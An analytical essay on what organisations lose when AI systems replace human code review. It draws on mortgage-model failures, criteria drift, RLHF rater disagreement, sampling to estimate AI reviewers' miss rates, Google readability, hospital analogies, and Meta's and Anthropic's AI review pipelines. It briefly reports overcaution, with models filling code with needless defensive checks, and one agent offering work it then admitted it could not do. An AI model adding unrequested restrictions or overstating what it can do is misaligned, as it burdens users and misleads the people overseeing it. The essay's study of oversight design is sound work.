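This may have happened in the US mortgage market before the financial crisis. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) distinguishes hard information about a borrower, such as a credit score, from soft information that an outsider can't verify. For example, a loan officer might suspect that an applicant is about to lose their job, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

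Finding such things out takes time. A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to spend that time because it loses money if the borrower defaults. A lender that sells the loan to investors through securitisation has less reason. The investors see only the hard information, so they pay the same for a loan to a sound borrower as for a loan to a doubtful one with the same score.

Rajan and colleagues examined nearly 3 million securitised subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued from 1997 to 2006. On average, lenders securitised about 35% of subprime loans up to 2000 and about 70% afterwards. A borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997, but 50% by 2006, which suggests that lenders had come to rely much more on hard information.

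The next step was to fit a statistical model to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000. It used hard information to predict whether a borrower would default within two years. Rajan and colleagues then applied the same model, unchanged, to later loans:

| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
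| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

By 2006 the model predicted less than a quarter of the defaults that occurred. Its errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, where an officer's enquiries would have been most useful.

Falling house prices explain part of the gap for the last two years. But the model also predicted too few defaults among loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year and accounted for changes in house prices, about half the error remained. They also fitted models to low-documentation loans from the late 1990s, before securitisation grew rapidly, and predicted defaults in 1999 and 2000 to within one percentage point.

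Nobody observed the soft information directly, so its disappearance is an inference, and there is good reason to doubt that it explains all of the models' failures. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) studied mortgages issued from 2004 to 2016 and found that default models also failed on loans issued after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues blame had almost vanished. Both machine-learning and traditional models failed. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in the economy that alter what a borrower's details imply about their future.

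So models of this kind can fail even if reviewers behave as before. A change in how people review can also make them fail, and probably contributed here. The published article, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan and colleagues, 2015), adds that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even if other facts suggested a worse borrower.

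An AI code reviewer could fail in a similar way. Suppose the payments company's records show that small changes with passing tests almost never cause trouble. This may be partly because authors took more care over code that a colleague would read, and because reviewers sent bad changes back. Once colleagues stop reviewing, a small change with passing tests may be riskier than the records suggest.

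Retraining on recent cases helps. Refitting the mortgage model each year cut its error on 2006 loans from 25.5 to 15.1 percentage points. Lenders can do this because they see which borrowers stop paying, but a company may never find out about a fault in code that nobody reads.

### Knowing what you want after you see it

A company could try to replace its reviewers' judgement by writing down their criteria before they leave. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) that people struggle to write down their criteria in advance, even for a small task.

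In one study, nine people who used language models at work tried a tool for building automatic checks. In the standard task, a model had read 100 tweets and listed up to three well-known people, organisations or other entities from each. The tool suggested criteria for a good list, and participants could edit these, add their own and grade some of the lists as good or bad. The tool then looked for checks that agreed with their grades.

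Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. But while grading, five of them thought of new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria as they grade.

Two participants interpreted the rule against hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one didn't want Nike on the list at all, while the other wanted it listed without the symbol. Both received the same check, which just looked for a hashtag character, so it suited only one of them. A third participant, who was unsure about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

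Not all of this drift is an improvement. Two participants began by failing any list that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that a list could pass if most of its entries were proper nouns. They may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what the model produced. The study also can't show how much an experienced reviewer's criteria would drift, because its nine participants had up to 40 minutes on a task that most of them hadn't chosen.

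Still, experienced reviewers meet new situations too. A reviewer at the payments company might not think to write a rule against rounding changes taking effect on the day the accountants close the books until somebody tries to make one that day. If the AI reviewer follows the written criteria and nobody reads what it approves, nobody can notice the missing rule before it causes a problem.

### From human raters to AI feedback

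AI companies have already replaced many human judgements with AI judgements when training language models. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The raters' choices train the reward model much as human reviewers' approvals could train an automated reviewer.

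In 2022, Anthropic researchers introduced Constitutional AI, in which an AI model guided by written principles makes many of the judgements. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the steps. Developers start with a model already trained on human feedback to be helpful, and give it prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. The model criticises each response using the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train a second model on the rewritten responses.

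The second model then produces pairs of responses. A feedback model receives each pair as a multiple-choice question, along with a randomly chosen principle. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label. In the original method, these labels replaced human judgements of harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness.

The main attraction was scale. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains, people mostly had to decide on the principles instead of producing tens of thousands of labels. In 2023, other researchers went further by having an off-the-shelf language model label pairs directly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they reported results as good as those from human labels on summaries and dialogue. The survey also points out that the preferences in such a system now come from whatever does the labelling rather than from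 a sample of people.

Lambert says in the 2026 lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* that AI-made data took over once models as capable as GPT-4 could produce it, because it was cheaper and faster. Developers also have AI systems grade responses against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular task.

Some systems revise their own rubrics, which could reduce the problem of missing criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training by comparing the current model's responses with a reference model's, which improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. So an AI system can also discover criteria by looking at outputs. This is harder when the system can't determine which output is better, and *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) acknowledges that the model comparing responses may misjudge things it can't verify, such as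 complex code. Comparing lists also couldn't have shown whether a particular participant wanted Nike on theirs.

Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude uses the company's current constitution to rank possible responses and produce other data that can be used to train future versions of Claude. But in a report on two models released that September, Anthropic wrote that it still engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

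### What else did the raters supply?

Human raters also disagreed with one another, and their disagreements were informative. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two sets of comparisons in which several people judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of about 10,000 pairs in one set and 24% of about 12,000 in the other, even after the researchers excluded cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

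Few of these disagreements looked like carelessness. Zhang and colleagues studied samples by hand and found that errors in the responses contributed to 14% of disagreements in one set and 24% in the other. Response length was a factor in about 40%. For example, raters split over whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces was better.

In about a fifth of the disagreements, the instruction was unclear. For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt. Both readings were reasonable, and the disagreement showed that the person writing the prompt hadn't settled which one they wanted.

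Disagreement between code reviewers can be useful in the same way. If one reviewer thinks the half-cent rule applies to refunds and another doesn't, the company may never have decided whether it does. If a single AI reviewer picks one reading and approves the change, nobody learns that there was a choice. An engineer could run the AI reviewer twenty times and look for different verdicts, but it may give the same answer every time, even on a question the company's accountants disagree about.

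Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges tend to pick one response as better even when people disagree. The judges also penalised models for asking the user to clarify an unclear request. Similarly, ordinary reward models favoured one response about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed.

But those reward models had learned from people. When several raters judge the same example, developers usually keep only the majority's choice, and the original release of one of the two datasets left out the examples with the most disagreement. So developers often threw away information about disagreement that human raters had supplied. Zhang and colleagues built reward models that predict a range of opinions instead of a single score, and these were better at telling divisive cases from clear ones. Developers may therefore need fewer human judgements if they make better use of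 the ones they have, but they still need some to know where people disagree.

People's judgements can also be a poor guide to what they want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people readily endorse principles such as "be helpful" without having thought about them, and that their answers can depend on the wording. This is a problem for both RLHF and Constitutional AI, since people have to choose the principles that Constitutional AI uses. Criteria drift suggests that people think harder about what they want when they judge particular cases than when they approve a general principle.

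### How many cases does someone have to read?

An organisation that lets AI clear most cases can still estimate how often the AI misses something by having people read a random sample of the cleared cases. The calculation is simple if they find no misses.

Suppose the AI reviewer wrongly clears a share *p* of the cases it approves. The chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, find the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

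*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who haven't seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without one, a surgeon can be reasonably confident only that the risk is below 1%.

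The table shows what this means for code changes, assuming that each takes five minutes to read and that the AI clears 30,000 a day:

| Upper limit on the miss rate | Random cases to read, with no miss found | Reading time | Misses per day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours | 3 |

Establishing a limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 human readings, or about six weeks of full-time work for one person. This number hardly depends on how many cases the AI clears. The company in the table would have to read the equivalent of a tenth of one day's changes, while a company that clears 3,000 changes a year would have to read most of them.

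These figures are minimums. If the readers find one miss, they need about 4,700 readings in total to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. Even if the AI reviewer's true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, the chance of finding no misses in 3,000 readings is less than a quarter. The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every miss they see. If they spot only half, the company needs 6,000 readings instead of 3,000.

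The cases also have to be chosen at random. Customers' complaints and patients' appeals help find particular errors, but they can't be used to estimate the miss rate, because people who complain aren't a random sample.

The result applies only to the AI reviewer and the kinds of cases in the sample. If the company switches to a new model every month and wants the same assurance about each, it has to pay for 250 hours of reading a month. For some work, rereading a case isn't enough to show whether the reviewer was right. A radiologist who rereads a cleared mammogram can give a second opinion, but it may take two years to find out whether the woman had cancer.

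## How are standards passed on when people no longer review each other's work?

People can count the faults an AI reviewer misses only if they agree on what a fault is. One engineer may see a confusing variable name as a fault, while another wouldn't mention it. Team members come to agree on such things partly by reviewing one another's work.

Review passes on standards most directly when a comment corrects one person. Suppose an engineer at the payments company writes a routine that assumes US dollars whenever the currency is missing. The reviewer asks for an error message instead, and the engineer handles missing currencies that way from then on. If the engineer objects and others join the argument, the team has to decide what it wants, and later reviewers can point to the decision. Newcomers who missed the argument can infer what matters to the team from what reviewers challenge and what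 they let through.

Newcomers can also infer the wrong standards from reviews. Someone who watched the Microsoft reviewers correct layout but miss a security problem could reasonably have concluded that layout mattered more than security.

### Google's readability certification

Google made this kind of teaching a formal programme, which it calls readability. The rule that someone certified in the programming language must approve each code change comes from this programme. Google's *Knowledge Sharing*, which describes the company around 2019, traces the programme to Craig Silverstein, Google's third employee. Silverstein sat down with every new hire and went through their first major change line by line, commenting on everything from spacing to better ways of writing the code. New hires also learned which shared tools already existed. When Google began hiring too quickly for one person to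 do this, other engineers volunteered to help.

An engineer who wants certification in Java, for example, sends changes to a central group of reviewers. The reviewers comment on the code, citing the relevant guideline and explaining the reason for it. As the engineer learns the guidelines, the reviewers comment less, and eventually they grant the certificate. The engineer can then give this approval to their own changes and to other people's.

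At any time, about 20% of Google's engineers were taking part, including the 1% to 2% who were reviewers. In Modern Descartes' *Readability* (2023), a former reviewer reports reading roughly 100,000 lines of Python by hundreds of authors. Because these reviewers read code from across the company, they could notice when one team's habits drifted from everyone else's.

Google already had written standards, but few people could have read them all. The C++ style guide alone was 40 pages in 2019, and the supporting material was many times longer. A reviewer could pick out the rule an author needed at the time.

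The programme took a lot of time, and some engineers thought it had become a hazing ritual, especially once software could fix formatting automatically. Jaspan's *Measuring Engineering Productivity* describes how Google's researchers tested whether it was still worth the time. The teams responsible for Java and C++ promised in advance to abolish the programme if it wasn't. These languages had the best automatic tools, so human reviewers probably had the least left to teach.

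The researchers surveyed engineers who had just earned the certificate and analysed logs of their work. The engineers were satisfied with the process and said they had learned from it. Certified authors also got their changes through review faster, even allowing for their needing fewer reviewers. The language teams kept the programme and made it quicker.

That is what one would expect if authors and reviewers had come to share a standard, since they would have less to argue about. But certified authors may have been better programmers to begin with, although the researchers adjusted for how long people had worked at Google. The survey also left out anyone who had given up. The researchers asked engineers to rate their own code because they found no good direct measure of code quality.

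### Persuading the person behind the AI

If an AI system wrote the code, it is less clear whom a reviewer's comment teaches. Edward Yang, an engineer who works on the machine-learning library PyTorch, argues in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (2025) that the main purpose of review within a team should now be to bring people into agreement.

Yang's example is overly defensive code. Language models tend to fill programs with checks for things that can't happen, such as testing whether an amount is a number when an earlier step guarantees that it is. A reviewer who only wanted the checks removed could ask the AI to do it. Yang sends the comment to the person directing the AI, because that person either didn't read the code or didn't agree that the checks were bad. Unless the reviewer persuades that person, they will probably accept the same thing next time.

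Sometimes the two people disagree because one of them doesn't know what the rest of the system guarantees. Once they both understand those guarantees, the author can have the AI remove the needless checks before anyone else sees the change. Yang would therefore like comments on mechanical problems to disappear from review, which would let colleagues discuss how the new code works and what the system is supposed to do.

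This is one engineer's argument, without data, but it is persuasive for teams where people still direct the AI, because two people with different ideas of good code can get different code from the same model. It also implies that review can become lighter over time. Yang's ideal is to work with everyone as with long-standing senior teammates, whose small decisions need no checking. Google similarly stops requiring a second person's readability approval once an engineer has earned the certificate.

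### What do AI reviewers write?

An AI reviewer could also pass on a team's standards, if its comments contained them and programmers took notice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared the comments of human and AI reviewers in 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code. The conversations came from 300 open-source projects and dated from 2022 to November 2025. A language model sorted the opening comments into the nine categories that Bacchelli and Bird had used at Microsoft. Its labels agreed closely with one researcher's labels for a sample of 383.

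More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. About half of the human reviewers' comments also suggested improvements. But when people reviewed code by other people, 31% of their comments asked what the code did or why. Another 4% to 6% passed on knowledge, which AI reviewers rarely did. For example, some comments pointed the author to an existing file that showed how the project handled the same task.

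Reviewers on GitHub can write out a proposed replacement for some lines of code, which the author can accept directly. Zhong and colleagues measured how often authors adopted these suggestions:

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions made | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Adopted, all suggestions | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Adopted, improvements to the code | 59.2% | 16.8% |
| Adopted, defects | 53.7% | 16.7% |
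| Adopted, project knowledge | 75.8% | Too few to measure |

Authors were most willing to adopt suggestions about how the project does things, such as which conventions it follows. AI reviewers hardly ever made this kind of comment, which is the kind that most obviously passes on a standard.

The low adoption rate makes the AI reviewers look less useful than they were, because they made so many more suggestions than people did that authors adopted about 14,500 from each group. The rates may also differ because people write out replacement code only when they are fairly sure the author will want it, while an AI reviewer can make many suggestions with little effort.

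Zhong and colleagues examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of cases, the author had fixed the problem differently in 24.0%, and the author preferred another style or design in 10.2%. Models have improved a lot since November 2025 and probably make fewer wrong suggestions now, but they can't avoid clashes of preference without information about what the team prefers.

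AI comments also rarely started a discussion. When an AI reviewer commented first, 85% to 87% of conversations ended with that comment, while nearly half of the conversations between people continued past the first comment. An author who follows a comment without replying still improves the code, but this doesn't resolve a team's disagreement about a standard.

People also taught less when the author was an AI. Only 17% of their comments on AI-written code were questions, and they were nearly three times as likely to state what they wanted without asking anything or saying what was wrong. In one long conversation, an AI agent offered to split a change in two, then admitted that it couldn't, and the reviewer rebuked it. A colleague would probably have remembered the rebuke, but Yang points out that today's language models start afresh each time, so it won't affect the next change unless somebody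 writes it down.

AI may also have written some of the comments in the human group, since people can paste an AI's comment under their own name. The real differences between people and AI would then be larger or smaller than the measured ones, depending on what people pasted.

### When doctors stopped visiting the reading room

Hospitals have already been through a similar change. When X-rays were on film, doctors who wanted to see a patient's images generally went to the radiology department, where they could ask the radiologist about them. Digital systems let them open the images anywhere.

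Reiner, Siegel and colleagues (1999), in *Impact of filmless radiology on frequency of clinician consultations with radiologists*, measured how going filmless affected consultations at a veterans' hospital in Baltimore. In-person consultation rates fell by 82% for ordinary X-rays and 44% for cross-sectional images, such as CT scans, even though the hospital was producing more images than before. The main reason was that doctors no longer had to come in person to see the images.

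In *Impact of filmless imaging on the frequency of clinician review* (Reiner, Siegel and colleagues, 1998), 98% of the doctors surveyed said the new system made images easier to get. Nobody had intended the walk to the radiology department as teaching, and most doctors were presumably glad to give it up.

But the visits had given doctors a chance to learn which faint shadows worried the radiologist, and radiologists a chance to hear which findings had changed a patient's treatment. The physician Robert Wachter, quoted in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (2026), remembers the chest reading room as the "beating heart" of a Philadelphia hospital in the 1980s. By the mid-2010s, he writes, many internal medicine trainees barely knew where the radiology department was.

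Many of the conversations moved to the telephone. *The Radiology Virtual Reading Room* cites a study in which 33.9% of consultations produced a new finding, a different view of how serious a known finding was, or new advice on what to do, any of which can matter a great deal to patients. But a doctor who telephones already has a question, while one who came for the film might have learned something without asking. Reiner and colleagues counted visits and didn't measure what anyone learned from them, so the size of this loss is unknown.

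### Computerised ordering in Pittsburgh

In 2002 a children's hospital in Pittsburgh introduced computerised ordering to reduce errors. Doctors would type prescriptions and other instructions into a computer instead of writing them on paper. The hospital switched over completely in six days.

Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, compared deaths among children transferred from other hospitals before and after the hospital introduced the system. In the 13 months before, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). At the earlier rate, about 15 would have died. After adjustment for other risks, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

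Other hospitals had better results:

| Hospital | Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred from other hospitals | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | Children in intensive care | 4.2% | 3.46%, a fall that could be due to chance |
| Stanford | All patients at a children's hospital | – | 20% lower after adjustment |
| Riyadh | Intensive care patients aged 12 and over | 23.4% | 20.8%, with no difference after adjustment |

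*Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011) provides the Riyadh figures and also reports the results from Seattle and Stanford. Seattle is the most useful comparison because it installed the same system as Pittsburgh.

Several things went wrong at once in Pittsburgh. Doctors had previously written orders while a sick child was still on the way, but the new system didn't accept orders until the child had arrived. Each order then took a minute or two to enter. *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) reports that writing one by hand had taken a few seconds. The hospital also moved drugs from the bedside to a central pharmacy. A commentary summarised by Al-Dorzi and colleagues adds that nurses spent more time at computers and talked less with doctors face to face.

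Other evidence suggests that computerised ordering can reduce such talk. *The brave new world of electronic communications*, in Today's Hospitalist, describes a hospital group in Ann Arbor where nurses used to page a doctor, who called back to discuss the order. With the new system, the doctor read the page and entered the order at the nearest computer. Within two weeks the nurses were calling meetings about the lost contact. One person interviewed for Dykstra's *Computerized Physician Order Entry and Communication* (2003) complained that people "aren't around as much to ask questions to". *The effects of computerized provider order entry implementation on communication in intensive care units* also found that communication suffered, but only in the short term.

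Before Seattle switched, its leaders met Pittsburgh's to work out what had gone wrong there. Seattle prepared standard sets of orders that doctors could enter quickly, kept a way to get drugs in an emergency without using the computer, and stressed that doctors and nurses should still talk face to face (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006, *Computerized provider order entry implementation*).

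Stanford learned from both hospitals. Its chief medical information officer, Christopher Longhurst, said in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that Pittsburgh's extra deaths had all come in the first three months. He thought delays were one likely cause, and that faster delivery of urgent drugs, scans and laboratory results might help explain Stanford's lower death rate. Another possible reason was that doctors could now read nurses' notes without going to the bedside, which removed an occasion for talk but may have given doctors better information.

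It is hard to say how much, if at all, the loss of talk contributed to the deaths in Pittsburgh. Delay is a more obvious possible cause, since these children urgently needed treatment. The study also compared a full year before the switch with five months after it that fell mostly in winter, when children's infections are more common. The Seattle hospital made several changes at once, and its study counted a different group of patients. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) calls the two studies "almost non-comparable" because their designs and the way the hospitals introduced the system differed so much.

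Seattle does show that an organisation can notice that a conversation has stopped happening and ask people to have it anyway. Its leaders could do this because Pittsburgh had published an embarrassing result and was willing to discuss it. A software team that stops reviewing code is unlikely to get such a clear warning, because its members' ideas of good work can diverge for years without anyone measuring the consequences.

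### Writing the standards down

Software teams may be able to replace some of what reviewers passed on by writing their standards in an instruction file, such as the AGENTS.md files that many coding agents read before they start work. A reader of Yang's post reasonably raised this as an objection to the claim that language models have no memory. If the payments company writes "never assume a currency" in the file, its AI reviewer can apply the rule to every later change.

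This makes standards more consistent, as Google found with its automatic checkers. Once somebody added a rule to a checker, every engineer who used it learned the rule, and human reviewers could teach other things. An AI reviewer can also handle rules that are too vague for an ordinary checker, such as requiring comments to explain why the code does something unusual. It can search 40 pages of guidelines for each of 30,000 changes a day, while Google's programme needed more reviewers whenever the company hired more engineers.

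Written rules can be fairer too. A newcomer can read them before writing any code and doesn't have to guess at a particular reviewer's taste. A reviewer who has to write down a preference for everyone to see may realise there is no good reason for it.

But people can write down only the standards they are aware of, and the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed suggests that people discover many of their standards while judging particular cases. A file may also include a rule without the reason for it. Suppose the rule in the payments company's file is to round half a cent to the nearest even digit, and the company expands to a country whose tax office requires rounding up. A human reviewer who knew that the rule came from the accountants would think to ask them. An AI reviewer might too, if the file included where the rule came from, so the company should record the reason for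 each rule.

Writing a standard into a file also doesn't make people agree on it. An AI following the file can remove every needless check from the code while the engineers who direct it still disagree about when a check is needless. Disagreement about matters such as spacing is harmless, and the engineers can forget the rule. Disagreement about whether a payment should go through when the fraud check is unavailable is more serious, because somebody has to decide what to write in the file.

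If each team writes its own file, the teams' rules can diverge. Google found that teams working on similar problems often produced conflicting guides. Its central group of reviewers could notice these differences because they read code from across the company. An AI reviewer that reads only one team's file will enforce that team's habits consistently, without seeing how they differ from other teams'.

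### Who revises the file?

In Google's experience with documentation, important guidance needs a named owner. Readers may notice that a page is out of date without knowing enough to rewrite it, so Google let them report problems to the owner from the page itself. This works as long as people read the guidance and find its mistakes irritating enough to report.

When AI writes and reviews the code, people spend almost no effort complying with a bad rule. An engineer who had to rewrite a routine to satisfy a pointless rule might have argued with the reviewer, who might have changed the rule. A coding agent rewrites the routine in seconds, and nobody complains. The rule can then last for years, and its owner may take the lack of complaints as a sign that it is good.

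Where people still write the code or read the AI's comments, the owner can learn from the comments they reject. If engineers keep overriding the same rule, it probably needs changing. But in the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, most people who ignored an AI comment didn't reply, so an owner often wouldn't know why they had ignored it. The company could ask for a one-line reason whenever someone rejects a comment.

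If agents accept every comment, the owner has no rejections to read and would have to look for disputed cases. For example, the owner could choose a few changes each month that the AI reviewer had sent back and show them to engineers from different teams. The engineers could first write down separately whether they would have sent each change back, so that nobody just agrees with the most senior person. Where their answers differ, they don't share a standard, and they can argue about it before they edit the file.

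## Which functions do AI-run review pipelines keep, and which do they drop unnoticed?

In an AI-run review pipeline, AI systems examine and approve actions, and people take part only in some cases or not at all. A few companies have described their pipelines in enough detail to check which of the six functions they keep. The examples below all come from software, and people who run the pipelines wrote many of the accounts. A pipeline may also keep a function that its account doesn't mention.

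### Meta's RADAR

Meta introduced RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a pipeline that lets some code changes land without a human reviewer, because code was arriving faster than people could read it. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that developers each produced 51% more changes than a year earlier, and that the changes contained about twice as much code. AI agents accounted for over 80% of the growth, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

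RADAR treats a change differently depending on its source. Some changes come from scripts that make the same mechanical edit throughout the code. People vet each script once, and its changes then skip individual review. Others come from RACER, an AI agent that follows written instructions, called runbooks, for jobs such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies for RADAR only if, over the past 60 days, it landed enough changes to judge by, caused no production incidents, and produced few changes that people rejected or reverted.

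Each of the AI agent's changes then has to pass three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude some code altogether, including code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting.
2. A statistical model, the Diff Risk Score, predicts how likely the change is to cause trouble. Normally only the safest 20% of changes pass, or the safest 50% for runbooks with a strong record.
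3. A language model reads the code and looks for signs of safety, such as added tests, and signs of risk, such as security holes. It accepts a change only if every part looks safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

The rules for code that people write are stricter. By default, authors can merge only the safest 5% of their changes before a colleague reviews them, and a further check can remove even that later review.

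RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that people reverted RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and that RADAR's changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often.

Much of that gap would exist even without any review, because RADAR handles the changes least likely to cause trouble. To illustrate the risk score, Adams and colleagues describe a setting that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then cause 40% of the incidents, so an unflagged change would be about one-thirteenth as likely to cause an incident as a flagged one, before any review.

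According to a footnote, experts examined all of the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This more direct evidence suggests that removing the reviewer did little harm to error-catching on these changes, though the experts were judging in hindsight.

Meta has also loosened the risk score's limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that RADAR stayed safe, but they give only one revert rate and one incident rate for all 535,290 changes. Without separate figures for before and after, readers can't tell whether loosening the limit changed either rate.

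How much time RADAR saves is also unclear. Adams and colleagues report an "over 330%" reduction in the median time to close a change, but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. DX's *What are code reviews even for*, a newsletter article on engineering productivity, interprets the figure as 3.3 times as fast, or a reduction of about 70%. RADAR's changes also spent 35% less time in review than human-reviewed changes. Neither comparison accounts for RADAR's changes being simpler.

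RADAR replaces some of the pacing that reviewers used to supply. Each runbook has a daily cap, between 10 and 2,000 changes, and approved changes from AI agents land after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. But the caps are meant to stop any one runbook from flooding the queue, so the total can grow as Meta adds runbooks. Changes from scripts and from people have no daily cap. Adams and colleagues don't report how often anyone has used the delay to reject a change.

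Meta originally developed the risk score to let low-risk changes through during code freezes, when the company otherwise stops merging code. Meta (2025) counted 19 uses for its risk tools, and the number was growing.

Accountability depends on who wrote the code. People can use RADAR only if they have an on-call rotation, so that an engineer is ready to respond if a change breaks something. Adams and colleagues don't explain who answers for a change that an AI agent wrote and RADAR approved.

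RADAR still uses people's judgements, since a runbook qualifies partly on how rarely people rejected its changes. But once those changes land automatically, people judge fewer of them. The rejection rate for the next 60 days is then based on fewer judgements, and could stay low simply because fewer changes are reviewed. People had been contributing a good deal, as RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week and only 59% of its changes landed without human revisions.

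Adams and colleagues do consider learning. They write that their "network analysis" shows a favourable trade-off between efficiency and shared knowledge so far, because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review. That is plausible, since reviewers learn little from repeated removals of unused code. But they don't describe the analysis or give its results, and they warn that the balance may shift as RADAR takes on more.

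### How the Claude Code team reviews code

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes how the team checks that code.

Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without having seen the first agent's work. Once the request is open, several agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding. A separate review covers security, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. After the merge, Anthropic employees use the new version before customers do, and the team can quickly turn off a feature.

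According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's commentary on the process, some code always needs approval from a person, and an agent's approval never counts. This code includes billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that control automatic tests.

From June to September, the team more than doubled its merges, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. This result is impressive and doesn't have RADAR's selection problem, because it covers all the team's changes. But the number of reverts may still have grown. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before.

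Wang and colleagues say review has two purposes, finding problems before customers do and building a shared understanding of the code. The team's goal covers only the first. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the change's author, without more reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments people write and how long a change waits for a person.

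These measures are flawed because they treat human comments only as something to reduce. Zhong and colleagues found that many human comments ask what the code does or why. If such questions disappeared from the Claude Code team's reviews, its measures would show an improvement, just as they would if people stopped arguing about spacing.

The team knows about the function it isn't measuring. Osmani, who co-wrote the post, said in a June essay, *Agentic Code Review* (2026), that teams used to learn how a system fitted together "as a side effect" of reading one another's changes, and that much of this was not deliberate.

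Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), based on a talk by director of engineering Fiona Fung, reports that engineers on her team used to take questions to the person who wrote the code. They now ask Claude first, partly because Claude has helped with every change and knowing the author's name is no longer enough.

Asking the author a question about their code also shows them that it was unclear, and sometimes starts a conversation about whether it should work that way at all. Asking Claude is probably quicker, and Claude is available when the author is away, but the question may not reach anyone else on the team.

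InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. This may be less of a change than it sounds, because few programmers ever understood the whole of a large program, even with review. It matters more that somebody understands each important part. Fung does want specialists to review security-sensitive code, which should preserve some of this knowledge.

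For accountability, the team has a rule that Wang and colleagues state as "You land it, you own it". The author and the engineer on call watch the change after it merges. The rule gives every change a named owner, even when no second person reads it.

The team relies partly on its past failures for feedback. According to paddo, the team turns every incident into a test case for the AI reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer's model, tools or instructions that doesn't improve the score. These test cases are a good substitute for human labels on faults that cause incidents, but they can't cover faults that nobody has discovered.

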